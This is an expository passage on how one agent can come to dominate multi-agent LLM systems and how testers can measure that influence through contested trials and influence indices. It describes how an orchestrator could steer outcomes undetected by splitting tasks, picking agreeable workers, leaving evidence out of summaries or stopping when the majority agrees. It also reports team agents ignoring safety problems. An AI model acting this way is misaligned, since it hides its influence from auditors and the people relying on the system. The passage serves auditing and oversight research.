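| Moen | not in its own right | the agents vote honestly, and the procedure affects the decision |
| Flanagan | possibly, if dictatorship is the group's accepted rule | a known rule connects the agents' attitudes to the group's decision |
| Alexander and Morley | possibly, but A's attitudes explain it | for an irreducible agent, the agents' own attitudes and interactions cannot explain the decisions |

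A coherence test is enough to show that a group is an agent only on the behavioural view, and only if its members stay in place. Under those conditions, the dictator confound doesn't undermine that claim, but an auditor who wants to change the system's goals still has to find out whether those goals are A's.

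## How one agent comes to decide in multi-agent AI systems

Designers can deliberately let one agent make the final decision. An agent can also come to dominate a system that was meant to let every agent influence decisions, and how the agents are connected affects how easily this happens.

### Four common arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of connecting several agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark (a standard set of tasks), giving each arrangement the same total computing budget. The table shows average success rates over all six benchmarks, and over two with very different results.

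| Arrangement | How the agents work | All six | Finance | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one agent does everything | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | workers never communicate, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Decentralized | all the agents debate with each other and look for a consensus | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
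| Centralized | workers communicate only with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Hybrid | workers have an orchestrator and can also exchange some messages directly | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

The task affected performance more than the arrangement of the agents did. Financial research divides into parts that several agents can do at once, such as reading company filings and the news. The planning tasks, which involved making items in Minecraft, needed a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used much of their budget on messages. On average, teams with an orchestrator did about as well as teams that debated openly, so a system's performance is a poor guide to whether one agent is in charge.

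A diagram of the connections between agents does not show whether one of them decides for the group. In Kim and colleagues' model, an orchestrator also has a policy that covers how it combines the workers' outputs, whether it can override their decisions, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops. None of the published comparisons varies only the power to override, so they do not show how much that power matters.

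Results from a web research benchmark suggest that workers contribute a good deal even when an orchestrator is in charge. Kim and colleagues tested a strong and a weak model from the same company in both roles. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than the reverse for all three companies: 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's and 23% against 18% for Google's. With about 100 tasks per combination, any one of these gaps could be due to chance. The benchmark also measured answer quality, and the agents had no conflicting preferences, so we can't infer who would have won a disagreement.

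Real systems may not fit into one of the four arrangements. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places centralized and decentralized systems on a scale according to how much an orchestrator leaves for other agents to decide. In its experiments, changing how much the orchestrator decided had only a modest effect on how the agents organised themselves. The type of task and the information the system retained mattered more.

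### One task in a centralized system

Suppose agent A is the orchestrator of the supplier system, and the agents hold the views they had originally. A and B want to switch suppliers. C thinks a missed deadline would do no serious damage, while D and E think the supplier will deliver on time. A can settle the outcome at six points:

1. Splitting the task. If A asks about the deadline and the damage separately, majorities answer yes to both and the system recommends a switch. If A asks only whether to switch, three of the five agents say no.
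2. Choosing whom to ask. On the deadline question, a panel of B, C and D says yes by two votes to one. A panel of C, D and E says no.
3. Summarizing reports. The workers learn about each other's findings only through A. If D has evidence that the supplier will deliver on time, A can leave it out of the summary that C receives.
4. Overriding the workers. If A has this power, it can recommend the switch even though C, D and E all oppose it.
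5. Writing the answer. A can present a narrow majority as a firm recommendation, or add so many caveats that the company does nothing.
6. Deciding when to stop. If the workers' opinions shift from round to round, A can end the discussion when the majority happens to agree with it.

Choosing when to stop can give an agent considerable power over the outcome. Kim and colleagues allowed their orchestrators up to five rounds. If the majority's answer after each round were a separate coin toss, A would have a 97% chance of seeing its preferred answer at least once in five rounds, and could stop there. Real opinions carry over between rounds, so the true figure would usually be lower.

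None of this requires A to scheme. An orchestrator that keeps asking until the answer seems right will also tend to end up with its own view. Removing A's power to override would leave the other five points, some of which are harder to spot in a log. If A picks workers inclined to agree with it, the log will show an orchestrator faithfully reporting what they told it.

Connecting the workers to each other only partly helps. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that methods for redesigning the network change which agents are connected, but the sending agent still chooses what the receiving agent sees.

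An orchestrator can also split a task so that nobody decides the most important question. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders, all running on the same model. The program had to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The team's instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the team had to favour one goal over the other.

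With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety document and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's work. Designers who want a team to act as responsibly as a single agent may therefore have good reason to let one agent decide.

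### How common one-agent decisions are

The best-known count is now mainly of historical interest. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reviewed 52 systems, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. The most common method, which they call dictatorial, gave one agent the final say. This agent was often appointed in advance, and designers gave it titles such as leader, judge, planner or critic. Most of the other systems that made group decisions used plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. Zhao and colleagues counted majority voting and consensus as plurality voting.

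Later surveys suggest that both methods remain common but give no comparable count. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* reports that most debate systems rely on majority voting, a judge or consensus. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes centralized systems as popular. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Kimi Agent Swarm among the systems in which one orchestrator hands out tasks and combines the results.

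*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) gives figures for one field, based on 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 82% fully implemented a multi-agent design, but about 57% had only partial central orchestration, which includes looser arrangements such as delegation through several levels. These figures describe who coordinates the work, which doesn't determine who decides the answer, since a system with a strong coordinator might still take a vote and one without a coordinator might leave the answer to a judge.

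### Forms of dominance

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes the orchestrator of a centralized system as having "global decision authority". An agent is a dictator in the formal sense only if its preference becomes the group's in every profile of individual preferences, so such authority does not make an agent a dictator. The table applies this definition to several kinds of dominance.

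| Form | Example | Is A a dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decider with settled views | A always submits its own answer | yes |
| Fixed decider that listens | A reads the other agents' reports and then decides | only if the reports never change its answer |
| A decider for each subject | A decides about deadlines and B about damage | no |
| A decider chosen anew each time | a vote or a random draw picks the agent that writes the answer | no, unless it always picks A |
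| Veto holder | the system can't recommend a switch unless A agrees | no, because A can't force a switch on its own |
| Agenda setter | A chooses the order of the votes | no, because some majorities win in any order |

In most systems that researchers call dictatorial, the deciding agent takes input from the others. *AgentCDM* (2025), for example, tests its method against an "informed dictatorial" one, in which a single agent reads all the others' outputs and makes the decision alone. Whether such an agent counts as a dictator depends on when a tester records the agents' views, and the table uses the views they held before reading the reports.

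Giving each subject its own decider can make a group incoherent. Suppose A decides between x and y, B between y and z, and C between z and x. If their rankings are random, the group's preferences form a cycle 25% of the time, as often as if it tossed a coin for each pair. The same approach keeps the group coherent on the supplier questions if the system derives the third answer from the other two.

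A group can be perfectly coherent without a dictator if it picks a new agent to decide each time. Zhao and colleagues tested a method they call blind dictatorship, which picks an agent at random and adopts its whole ranking. The result is as coherent as that agent's ranking, but a different agent may decide next time. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only rules that always give the same result for the same set of individual rankings. If five agents each formed an opinion on a yes-or-no question by tossing a fair coin, the group's decision would match any given agent's opinion 60% of the time under blind dictatorship, compared with 69% under majority voting.

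A tester can detect random selection by running the same profile several times, since the answer will change depending on which agent is selected. If the system instead draws a new agent for each pair of options, its preferences can again form cycles. With five agents and random rankings, this happens in 20% of profiles.

An agenda setter's power depends on what the others want. In Condorcet's example, whoever orders the votes can make any of the three options win. But if the other agents all rank x first, x wins in any order. An orchestrator that also chooses the options is harder to classify, because the formal definition takes the list of options as given. If A never mentions a cheaper supplier, no vote can show that the others would have preferred it.

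### Dominance that nobody planned

An agent can gain influence because others defer to it, even when the rules give it no special power. Bause and colleagues found, for example, that confident agents often had the most influence in discussions. Other experiments have varied the length of an agent's argument, its apparent expertise and the visibility of earlier votes.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* shows that an agent with complete authority over a group's answer can still be far from a dictator, because other agents can sway it. A representative agent answered questions with known answers after reading the opinions of five peers, some of which had been told to argue for a wrong answer. The opinions appeared in random order, so their position could not explain the results. Most models withstood one or two misleading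 peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. When all five were misleading, Gemma3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%.

On some questions about social bias that included enough information to settle the answer, a single misleading peer lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about ten points more when the peer argued for three paragraphs than when it wrote one sentence. The same model also made more mistakes on academic questions when three misleading peers stressed their experience than when they argued neutrally. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B did not, but it made more mistakes when its misleading peers ran on stronger models. These experiments tested the effects of peers' claimed and actual ability, and no peer had an official rank.

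*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which a vote determines which agent decides. Four agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, proposed answers to graduate-level science questions or voted for answers already proposed. The agent whose answer won then read all the others and wrote the final version. Normally the voters could not see which model had written an answer or how anyone else had voted.

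Letting the agents see earlier votes produced a bandwagon effect. The answer that received the first vote won in 67.8% of tasks, up from 54.1% when votes were hidden. Only the 13.7-point increase is evidence of herding, since good answers presumably attract votes at any stage, even when votes are hidden. Some agents cited an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it.

When the models' names were shown instead, GPT-5's answers won 40.9% of the time, up from 29.8%. GPT-5 also voted for itself more often, in 88.4% of its votes instead of 81.0%, so the increase was not simply deference to a famous name. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of tasks. GPT-5 was still far from being a near-dictator. Its wins also overstate its influence, because the questions were multiple-choice and three of the four models got about 85% of them right on their own. When the agents all choose the same option,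 it matters little which one writes the answer.

The models in both experiments are old, and newer ones may defer less or differently. Even so, the results show that small design choices, such as whether to display a running tally, can change how much power an agent has.

### Groups without a leader

A group can settle on one answer without any agent leading it there. The experiment described earlier, from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026), was a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen copies of a model each picked one of two words. Both gained points if the words matched and lost a smaller number if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. The agents did not know they were part of a group, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

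To study groups of up to a million agents, the experimenters measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, and simulated the game from those probabilities. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Besides the reversals already described, some groups strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and others developed a preference where single agents had almost none.

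Group size affected how strongly a group preferred one word over another and sometimes which word it preferred. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with five copies would have missed the reversal. Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

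In small groups, a word that gains a slight lead by chance soon fills most of the agents' memories, so one or two early choices can probably settle the outcome. An agent whose early choice does this decides the outcome only for that run. In large groups, these chance leads average out, the result depends on how the model responds to its memories, and no single agent has much effect.

A dictator's initial preference can't explain a reversal, because all the copies began with the same tendency and the group went against it. The reversal also violates the spirit of Arrow's unanimity condition, so a consistent choice by such a group does not point to a dictator. It also doesn't show that the group is an agent, since each copy was only trying to match its current partner.

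## Measuring influence when agents disagree

A member's influence on a yes-or-no decision is the probability that flipping its vote would flip the group's answer. The standard calculation assumes that the other members vote by independent coin tosses, which *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, calls the impartial culture assumption. If five members decide by majority, A's vote matters only when the other four split two to two. This happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of their votes, so A's influence is 3/8. If A is a dictator, A's influence is 1 and every other member's is 0.

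Now suppose A has three votes, the other four members have one each, and the group says yes if it has at least four yes votes. A gets its way unless all four others vote against it. This is the rule that made A nearly a dictator in the earlier comparison of cycle rates. A's vote matters in 14 of the 16 combinations of the others' votes, all except the two in which they are unanimous, so its influence is 7/8. B's vote matters only when A is on one side and C, D and E are all on the other, which happens in 2 of 16 combinations, so its influence is 1/8.

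| Rule | A's influence | Influence of each other member | A's Banzhaf share | A's Shapley-Shubik share | Distance from A's dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3/8 | 3/8 | 20% | 20% | 5/16 |
| A has three votes, four needed | 7/8 | 1/8 | 64% | 60% | 1/16 |
| A dictates | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Influence in this sense is also called the Banzhaf index. According to *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014), the geneticist Penrose introduced it and the lawyer Banzhaf independently popularized it. A's Banzhaf share is its influence divided by the total influence of all members. Under the weighted rule, A's share is 7/11, or 64%.

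The Shapley-Shubik index imagines the members joining the yes side one at a time in a random order, and credits the member whose votes bring the total up to four. A gets the credit if it joins second, third or fourth, so its share is 60%, and each of the others has 10%. A holds only 43% of the votes, which shows how far voting weights can understate an agent's power. (Researchers use the same averaging over orders to divide the credit for a team's success at a task, but that doesn't measure who decides.)

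The two indices rest on different assumptions about how often members agree. Suppose every member says yes with the same probability, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Members will then tend to vote alike, as models with similar training might, and the chance that a member's vote changes the outcome equals its Shapley-Shubik share. In a group of five that decides by majority, that chance is 20%, compared with 37.5% if each member votes by tossing a coin.

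The last column of the table gives the share of profiles in which the group's answer differs from A's. This share is the rule's distance from a dictatorship by A, and the smallest such distance across all members is its distance from the nearest dictatorship. For monotonic rules, in which an extra yes never changes the group's answer from yes to no, a tester can calculate the distance from A's influence, I. The group's answer matches A's vote in every profile where changing that vote would change the answer, and in half of the others. The group therefore agrees with A in (1 + I)/2 of profiles, and the distance is (1 − I)/2. For example, majority rule with five members agrees with any one member in 11/16 of profiles.

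If the voting rule isn't monotonic, a member can have an influence of 1 without being a dictator. Under the parity rule described earlier, the group says yes when an odd number of members do. Flipping anyone's vote always flips the answer, so all five members have an influence of 1, but the group agrees with each of them only half the time. A tester should therefore measure every member's influence, because one member has an influence of 1 and the rest have 0 only when that member is a dictator or the group always does the opposite of what that member wants.

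### Why agreement with the output is not influence

Suppose five workers, A to E, vote on a question, and a separate orchestrator, O, submits whatever the majority decides. In the log, O's answer will match the system's answer every time, because O's submission is the system's answer. But O's own preference has no effect on the result. Even if O prefers no, the system's answer is yes whenever at least three workers vote yes. O's influence is 0, and each worker's is 3/8.

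Asking O for its opinion in advance helps only if that opinion is independent of the workers'. Suppose each of the six agents has a 90% chance of holding the view their base model favours. The workers' majority will then match O's private opinion 89% of the time, even though O still has no influence. The shortcut for monotonic rules would put O's influence at 0.79, because it assumes the members' votes are independent.

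A similar gap appears in real systems. In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) had seven small models answer questions separately and combined their answers in various ways. They measured how strongly each model supported the chosen answers, and how much accuracy fell when they left that model out. On mathematics questions, the strongest model scored well on both measures. But on two harder benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, several models often supported the chosen answer even though leaving them out made no difference to accuracy or improved it. This comparison shows how useful each model was, not how much it controlled the answers, since a model could change many answers without changing how many were correct.

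Even an honest reporter can change the result by summarizing. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Kurni (2026) studies how much information the lead of a branch of workers must pass up to preserve the majority. Suppose nine workers are in three branches of three, and each lead reports only which side won in its branch. Four yes votes can then beat five no votes if two branches have two yes votes each and the third has none. If votes are random, the final answer contradicts the overall majority 10.5% of the time. This can't happen if the leads report vote counts. The leads' own preferences have no influence in either case.

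### Running a contested trial

A contested trial gives the agents conflicting preferences and records whose prevails. Suppose the system from the last example has to rank three suppliers, x, y and z, whose offers are equally good. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Give each of the six agents a random ranking of the suppliers, for example as the wishes of a department it represents.
2. Ask each agent privately which supplier it prefers in each pair, before it has read anything from the others.
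3. Run the system on each pair separately and record its choices. Three separate choices can form a cycle, whereas a request for a complete ranking would hide one.
4. Repeat with each ranking moved to the next agent, and with the underlying models moved between roles. If O's preference always wins, this shows whether the cause is the role, the model or something attractive about one of the suppliers.
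5. Save the workers' reports and give them to O again, with O's preference reversed.
6. Keep O's preference the same and give it reports from workers with the opposite preferences.
7. Score each trial on whose preference prevailed and on whether the group's three choices were free of cycles.

Steps 5 and 6 separate a dictator from a faithful reporter. On a choice between x and y, the tester would see these results:

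| O prefers | The reports favour | If O dictates | If O reports the majority | If choosing x needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | x | x | x |
| x | y | x | y | y |
| y | x | y | x | y |
| y | y | y | y | y |

In the last column, O can veto x but cannot impose it. If the tester always gave O a preference for y, this veto would look the same as dictatorship.

Zhao and colleagues used an arrangement similar to step 6. In one condition, a deciding agent read the other agents' ballots before answering. In another, which they call "mis-informed", it read random ballots. Comparing the two shows whether the decider uses what the others tell it. However, random ballots contain less information than real ones, so a fall in accuracy would not show that the decider defers to the others when it disagrees with them. Testing that requires replacement ballots as credible as the originals.

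Replaying saved reports misses some of O's influence, because in a replay O doesn't choose whom to ask, how to divide the task or when to stop. The tester therefore also needs full runs in which O has its preference from the start. If reversing that preference changed the outcome in 40% of full runs but only 10% of replays, after allowing for chance, most of O's influence would come from how it organizes the work.

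A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a measure of influence should allow for chance. Suppose the system chooses x 70% of the time when O prefers x and 30% of the time when O prefers y. Two runs in which O has opposite preferences will give different answers 58% of the time, but two runs in which O has the same preference will also differ 42% of the time. Counting changed answers would therefore exaggerate O's influence. A better measure is the difference between the rates at which the system chooses x under O's two preferences, which here is 40 percentage points.

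The coherence score shows whether dictatorship could explain the system's consistency. If no agent always wins and the group still avoids cycles, something other than a dictator must keep it coherent.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose O gets its way in all 60 trials. If O lost 5% of the time, it would have only a 4.6% chance of winning all 60 (0.95<sup>60</sup>). The tester can therefore be 95% confident that O loses less than about 5% of the time. In general, if O loses none of n trials, the 95% upper bound on its loss rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a loss. If O loses once, the tester needs 93 trials, not 60, to reach the 5% bound.

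No number of trials can prove that O never loses. An agent that loses 1% of the time has a 55% chance of winning all 60 trials. But the tester can choose profiles more likely to expose an exception. Under the weighted rule, A loses in 1/16 of random profiles, so there is a 28% chance that A wins all of 20 random trials. One trial in which the other four agents all oppose A would reveal the exception. Some trials should therefore set every other agent against the suspected dictator.

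The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 60 trials consist of 12 scenarios run five times each, and the system always gives the same answer to the same scenario, the tester has only 12 independent observations, and the bound rises from 5% to 22%. Testers can reduce this problem by writing more scenarios instead of repeating old ones.

The tester should name the suspected dictator in advance, especially in short tests. If five agents vote by majority in eight random profiles, there is a 5% chance that the result matches agent A's preference every time. The chance that it matches some agent's preference every time could be as high as 25%. A tester who finds such an agent should run new trials to check whether that agent is a dictator.

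### Preferences that do not last

An agent may not keep the preference the tester assigns. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) gave agents different roles in healthcare planning and had them score the importance of criteria such as patients' waiting times and staff overtime. The role descriptions stayed the same throughout. Before the agents communicated, all 12 measures of the difference between roles clearly went in the expected direction. After the agents exchanged scores, only three still clearly did, and six had clearly reversed. After they exchanged arguments, only one did, and three had reversed.

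This drift causes different problems depending on when it happens. If O never had the preference it was supposed to have, its defeat isn't evidence about its influence. The tester can use the private questions in step 2 to identify these trials and leave them out. But if O changes its mind after reading the workers' reports, the tester should keep the trial and score it by O's original preference. Leaving such trials out would make O look more like a dictator, because the remaining trials would be the ones in which O refused to give way.

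Giving agents evidence for their positions may make their disagreement last longer. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, each agent started with a yes-or-no stance and part of the evidence, and the experimenters controlled which agents could read each other's responses. But an agent with unique evidence might win because of that evidence, so to measure the influence of its preference, a tester would have to give the same evidence to a different agent in another trial.

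### Deference to a better answer

If a group always follows its strongest model on mathematics problems, the other models may be recognizing good answers. The strongest model is a dictator only if the group also follows it when it is wrong. A tester can check this by giving that model misleading evidence, or can avoid the issue by using questions with no right answer.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, took the second approach. They put 24 agents in each group, eight from each of three models in the same family, and gave each agent a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, every agent's memory contained only its own model's label, a meaningless string of five letters. At each step, one randomly chosen agent named a label and another added it to its memory. Nobody told the agents to agree, but nearly all the groups eventually settled on one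 label. The experimenters rotated the labels among the models, so a catchy label could not explain the results.

In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When two models from the same family had 12 agents each, the stronger one won between 67% and 83% of trials, depending on the family. This is substantial influence but far from dictatorship. Even Claude Opus 5, with half the agents in its group, lost 9 of 48 trials against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

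The result for single agents bears more directly on whether one agent decides. In groups with one agent from each of three Gemma 4 models, the largest model's label won 50% to 72% of trials, depending on how much the agents could remember, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The stronger models apparently win because they repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently. Minegishi and colleagues estimate that when 60% of an agent's memory is one label, the smallest Gemma 4 model says that label 72% of the time and the largest says it 77% of the time. This small difference can add up over the many exchanges of a long game. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, so no model clearly dominated.

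These groups had no orchestrator, and the agents exchanged single labels without giving reasons. The experiment therefore does not show what a strong model would do as an orchestrator, or whether a weak model in that role could outweigh stronger workers. Moving the models between roles, as in step 4, would test both.

The number of agents on each side can also matter when a question has a right answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents were less likely to abandon a correct answer when more of the other agents shared it. The size of the effect varied considerably between models and types of question. In a contested trial, the tester should therefore vary how many agents support each side. Otherwise, an agent that wins only with allies could look more powerful than it is.

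### Influence that depends on the subject

Averaging influence over many subjects can hide a separate dictator for each. Suppose A decides every question about deadlines and B decides every question about damage. If half the questions are about each subject, A and B both have an average influence of 1/2, the same as each member of a three-agent majority vote. The tester should therefore calculate influence separately for each subject, with enough trials in each to give a useful bound. At 60 trials per subject, four subjects would take 240 trials.

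As described earlier, Bause and colleagues found that the most influential agent changed from question to question. In their model, an agent's new belief is a mixture of its original belief, its current belief and its peers' beliefs:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij} b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is agent i's original belief, b<sub>i</sub>(t) is its belief after t rounds, γ<sub>i</sub> is its stubbornness, α<sub>i</sub> is how much of its current belief it keeps, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight it gives to agent j. For example, suppose A has a stubbornness of 0.5, B has a stubbornness of 0.1, and both pay attention only to their original beliefs and to each other. After many rounds, A's original belief accounts for 86% of the weight in the average of their final beliefs.

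With that much weight, A would also decide every yes-or-no question on which both agents started out certain, because B's 14% could never outweigh it. The same is true of any agent with more than half the weight, so an average weight only slightly above half can give an agent complete control of these decisions.

Bause and colleagues fitted this model to groups of five agents that deliberated for five rounds. The more stubborn agents tended to have the most influence. A classifier used measures such as an agent's confidence and how closely its initial belief matched the group's to judge whether that agent was the most influential. It was about 90% accurate, though in a group of five, always answering no would be right 80% of the time. Such measures could still help testers choose a suspect before running a contested trial. But the measures are only correlated with influence, and confident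 agents also tended to be more competent. To find out whether confidence itself gives an agent influence, a tester would have to vary how confident it sounds without changing its answer.

### Arguments as well as votes

Mathematical measures of influence treat each member's input as a vote, but agents usually explain their answers too. If reversing O's preference also makes it write a better argument, the tester can't tell whether the preference or the argument changed the result.

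*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of peers' answers and reasoning separately by editing the messages that agents received from peers who disagreed with them. Some agents saw only the answers, and others saw only the reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the answers alone would move an undecided agent from a 50% to a 64% chance of choosing the peer's answer over its own, and the reasoning alone would move it to 79%. Reasoning also had the larger effect for the other two models on questions about values, where the agents often had no reference answer to converge on.

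The tester can take the same approach to a contested trial, running it once with bare votes and once with explanations. The tester can also have one model write equally long arguments for both sides, then assign the arguments to the agents at random. If O still prevails, it is not because of the quality of its arguments.

A message's label also affected its influence in the experiments. When the experimenters presented a peer's response as the agent's own earlier answer, without changing the text, the agent leaned more towards it. This was enough to move an undecided agent to between 68% and 79%, depending on the model. Changing the response's position in the prompt made almost no difference. An orchestrator that reads its own draft alongside the workers' reports may therefore favour the draft simply because of its label. An experimenter could test this by swapping the labels on the draft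 and one of the reports.

In all three models, a stated track record affected an agent's influence more than professional status did. A professor with a poor record on similar questions had less influence than a peer with no description. Contested trials should therefore describe all the agents the same way, or rotate the descriptions along with the preferences.

Some agents change their answers on reflection even when nobody disagrees with them. Batra and colleagues controlled for this by having the same agents reconsider each question for the same number of rounds without seeing any peer's response. Only the difference between this condition and the one with peer responses counts as influence.

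Their results also suggest that an agent's written explanation is a poor guide to who persuaded it. They interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that had just read their peers' messages, 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 22% of those reconsidering alone. Much of the reasoning that followed may therefore have justified a choice the agent had already made.

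By the end of a discussion, the agents' votes may no longer show who disagreed. On questions where three agents initially disagreed, they were right or wrong together so often after twelve rounds of debate that they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Agents that reconsidered alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. In the shorter three-round debates, groups that started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A tester who saw only the final, unanimous votes could not tell whether the majority had won or one agent had persuaded the other two. These figures may not apply to larger models or mixed teams, because the three models tested had only about 8 to 10 billion parameters and each group consisted of copies of one model.

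## Removing and replacing agents

A contested trial changes what an agent wants. A tester can also change the agent itself, either by removing it (ablation) or by giving its role to a different model (replacement). Researchers mostly use these methods to find out which agents a team needs to succeed. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on the same teams and got very different answers about the orchestrator.

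### How to score an agent

For each set of agents S, let v(S) be the system's average score, such as the share of tasks it completes, when the tester alters only the agents in S. The leave-one-out effect of agent i is the change in score from altering i alone, v({i}) − v(∅). It is negative if the alteration harms performance.

The Shapley value averages the effect of altering i over every set of other agents that the tester might already have altered:

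$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

Here n is the number of agents. The formula gives the same result as averaging over random orders, as in the Shapley-Shubik index.

Suppose a team has an orchestrator, O, and two workers. It completes 60% of its tasks if O and at least one worker are present, and none otherwise. Removing agents then has these effects, in percentage points:

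| Agent removed | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| O | −60 | −40 |
| Worker 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Worker 2 | 0 | −10 |

O's Shapley value is smaller than its leave-one-out effect because removing O has no effect once both workers are gone. The workers' leave-one-out effects are zero because each can do the other's work. For a team of six, computing leave-one-out effects requires seven versions of the system, while computing Shapley values requires 64.

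Lu and colleagues applied these formulas to four alterations: removing an agent, asking a model to imagine the removal, replacing the agent's model, and rewriting its instructions with an automatic optimizer. They tested the four arrangements described earlier, from independent to hybrid, on crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), document research (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers, plus an orchestrator in the centralized and hybrid arrangements. All agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the replacement model was GPT-OSS-120B, from the same company.

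### The orchestrator's role and its occupant

In every centralized and hybrid system, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, averaged over different states of the rest of the team (a Shapley value between −0.16 and −0.34). Giving the orchestrator's role to the other model changed the success rate by only −4 to +3 percentage points.

The orchestrator had no tools for acting on the task. It planned the work, sent messages to the workers, decided when to stop and wrote the final answer. The teams therefore needed some agent to do these jobs, but their success hardly depended on which of the two models did them.

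Lu and colleagues also measured how concentrated the effects were, using normalized entropy. If p<sub>i</sub> is agent i's share of the total effect, ignoring signs, the measure is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 if one agent accounts for the whole effect and 1 if all the agents have equal effects. The results for PlanCraft were:

| Alteration and formula | Centralized | Hybrid |
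|---|---|---|
| Removal, Shapley | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Replacement, Shapley | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Removal, leave-one-out | 0.534 | 0.632 |
| Replacement, leave-one-out | 0.387 | 0.887 |

With Shapley values, removal effects were more concentrated than replacement effects in the centralized and hybrid systems on all four benchmarks. With leave-one-out, the order reversed for the centralized systems on PlanCraft and WorkBench. The entropy figures also don't measure the size of the effects. Across all agents, the median effect of replacement was only 0.012, and effects that small could be spread evenly by chance. The small effect of replacing the orchestrator is therefore better evidence than the entropy.

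### Why this does not show who decides

Removing an agent can show that a system needs its role, but not that the agent decides what the system does. In the LiveCodeBench teams, only the Coder could edit the program, and removing it had Shapley values of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two arrangements without an orchestrator. The Coder might still have written exactly what the Planner told it to. Similarly, a system may be unable to work without an orchestrator that only counts votes.

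Removing an agent can also change the aggregation rule. If we remove one of five voters and the other four decide by coin toss, they will tie on 37.5% of yes-or-no questions. The system then needs a tie-breaking rule, which it didn't need with five voters.

A near-zero replacement effect has several possible explanations:

- The role is powerful, but its instructions determine how any competent occupant uses it.
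- The two models want the same thing, which is especially plausible when they come from one company.
- The score does not register the difference. If two suppliers are equally good, recommending either one completes the task.
- The role has little influence over the decision, whoever occupies it.

The effect of replacement also depends on the new model. When Lu and colleagues tried Llama-3.2-3B as a substitute on PlanCraft, it took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. A large replacement effect may therefore mean only that the new model is less competent.

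A medical simulation shows how replacing an agent can have a modest effect even when that agent's role is powerful. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents in which the chair alone made the final decision. The department discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once, reused them word for word, and changed only the instructions given to the chair and its deputy.

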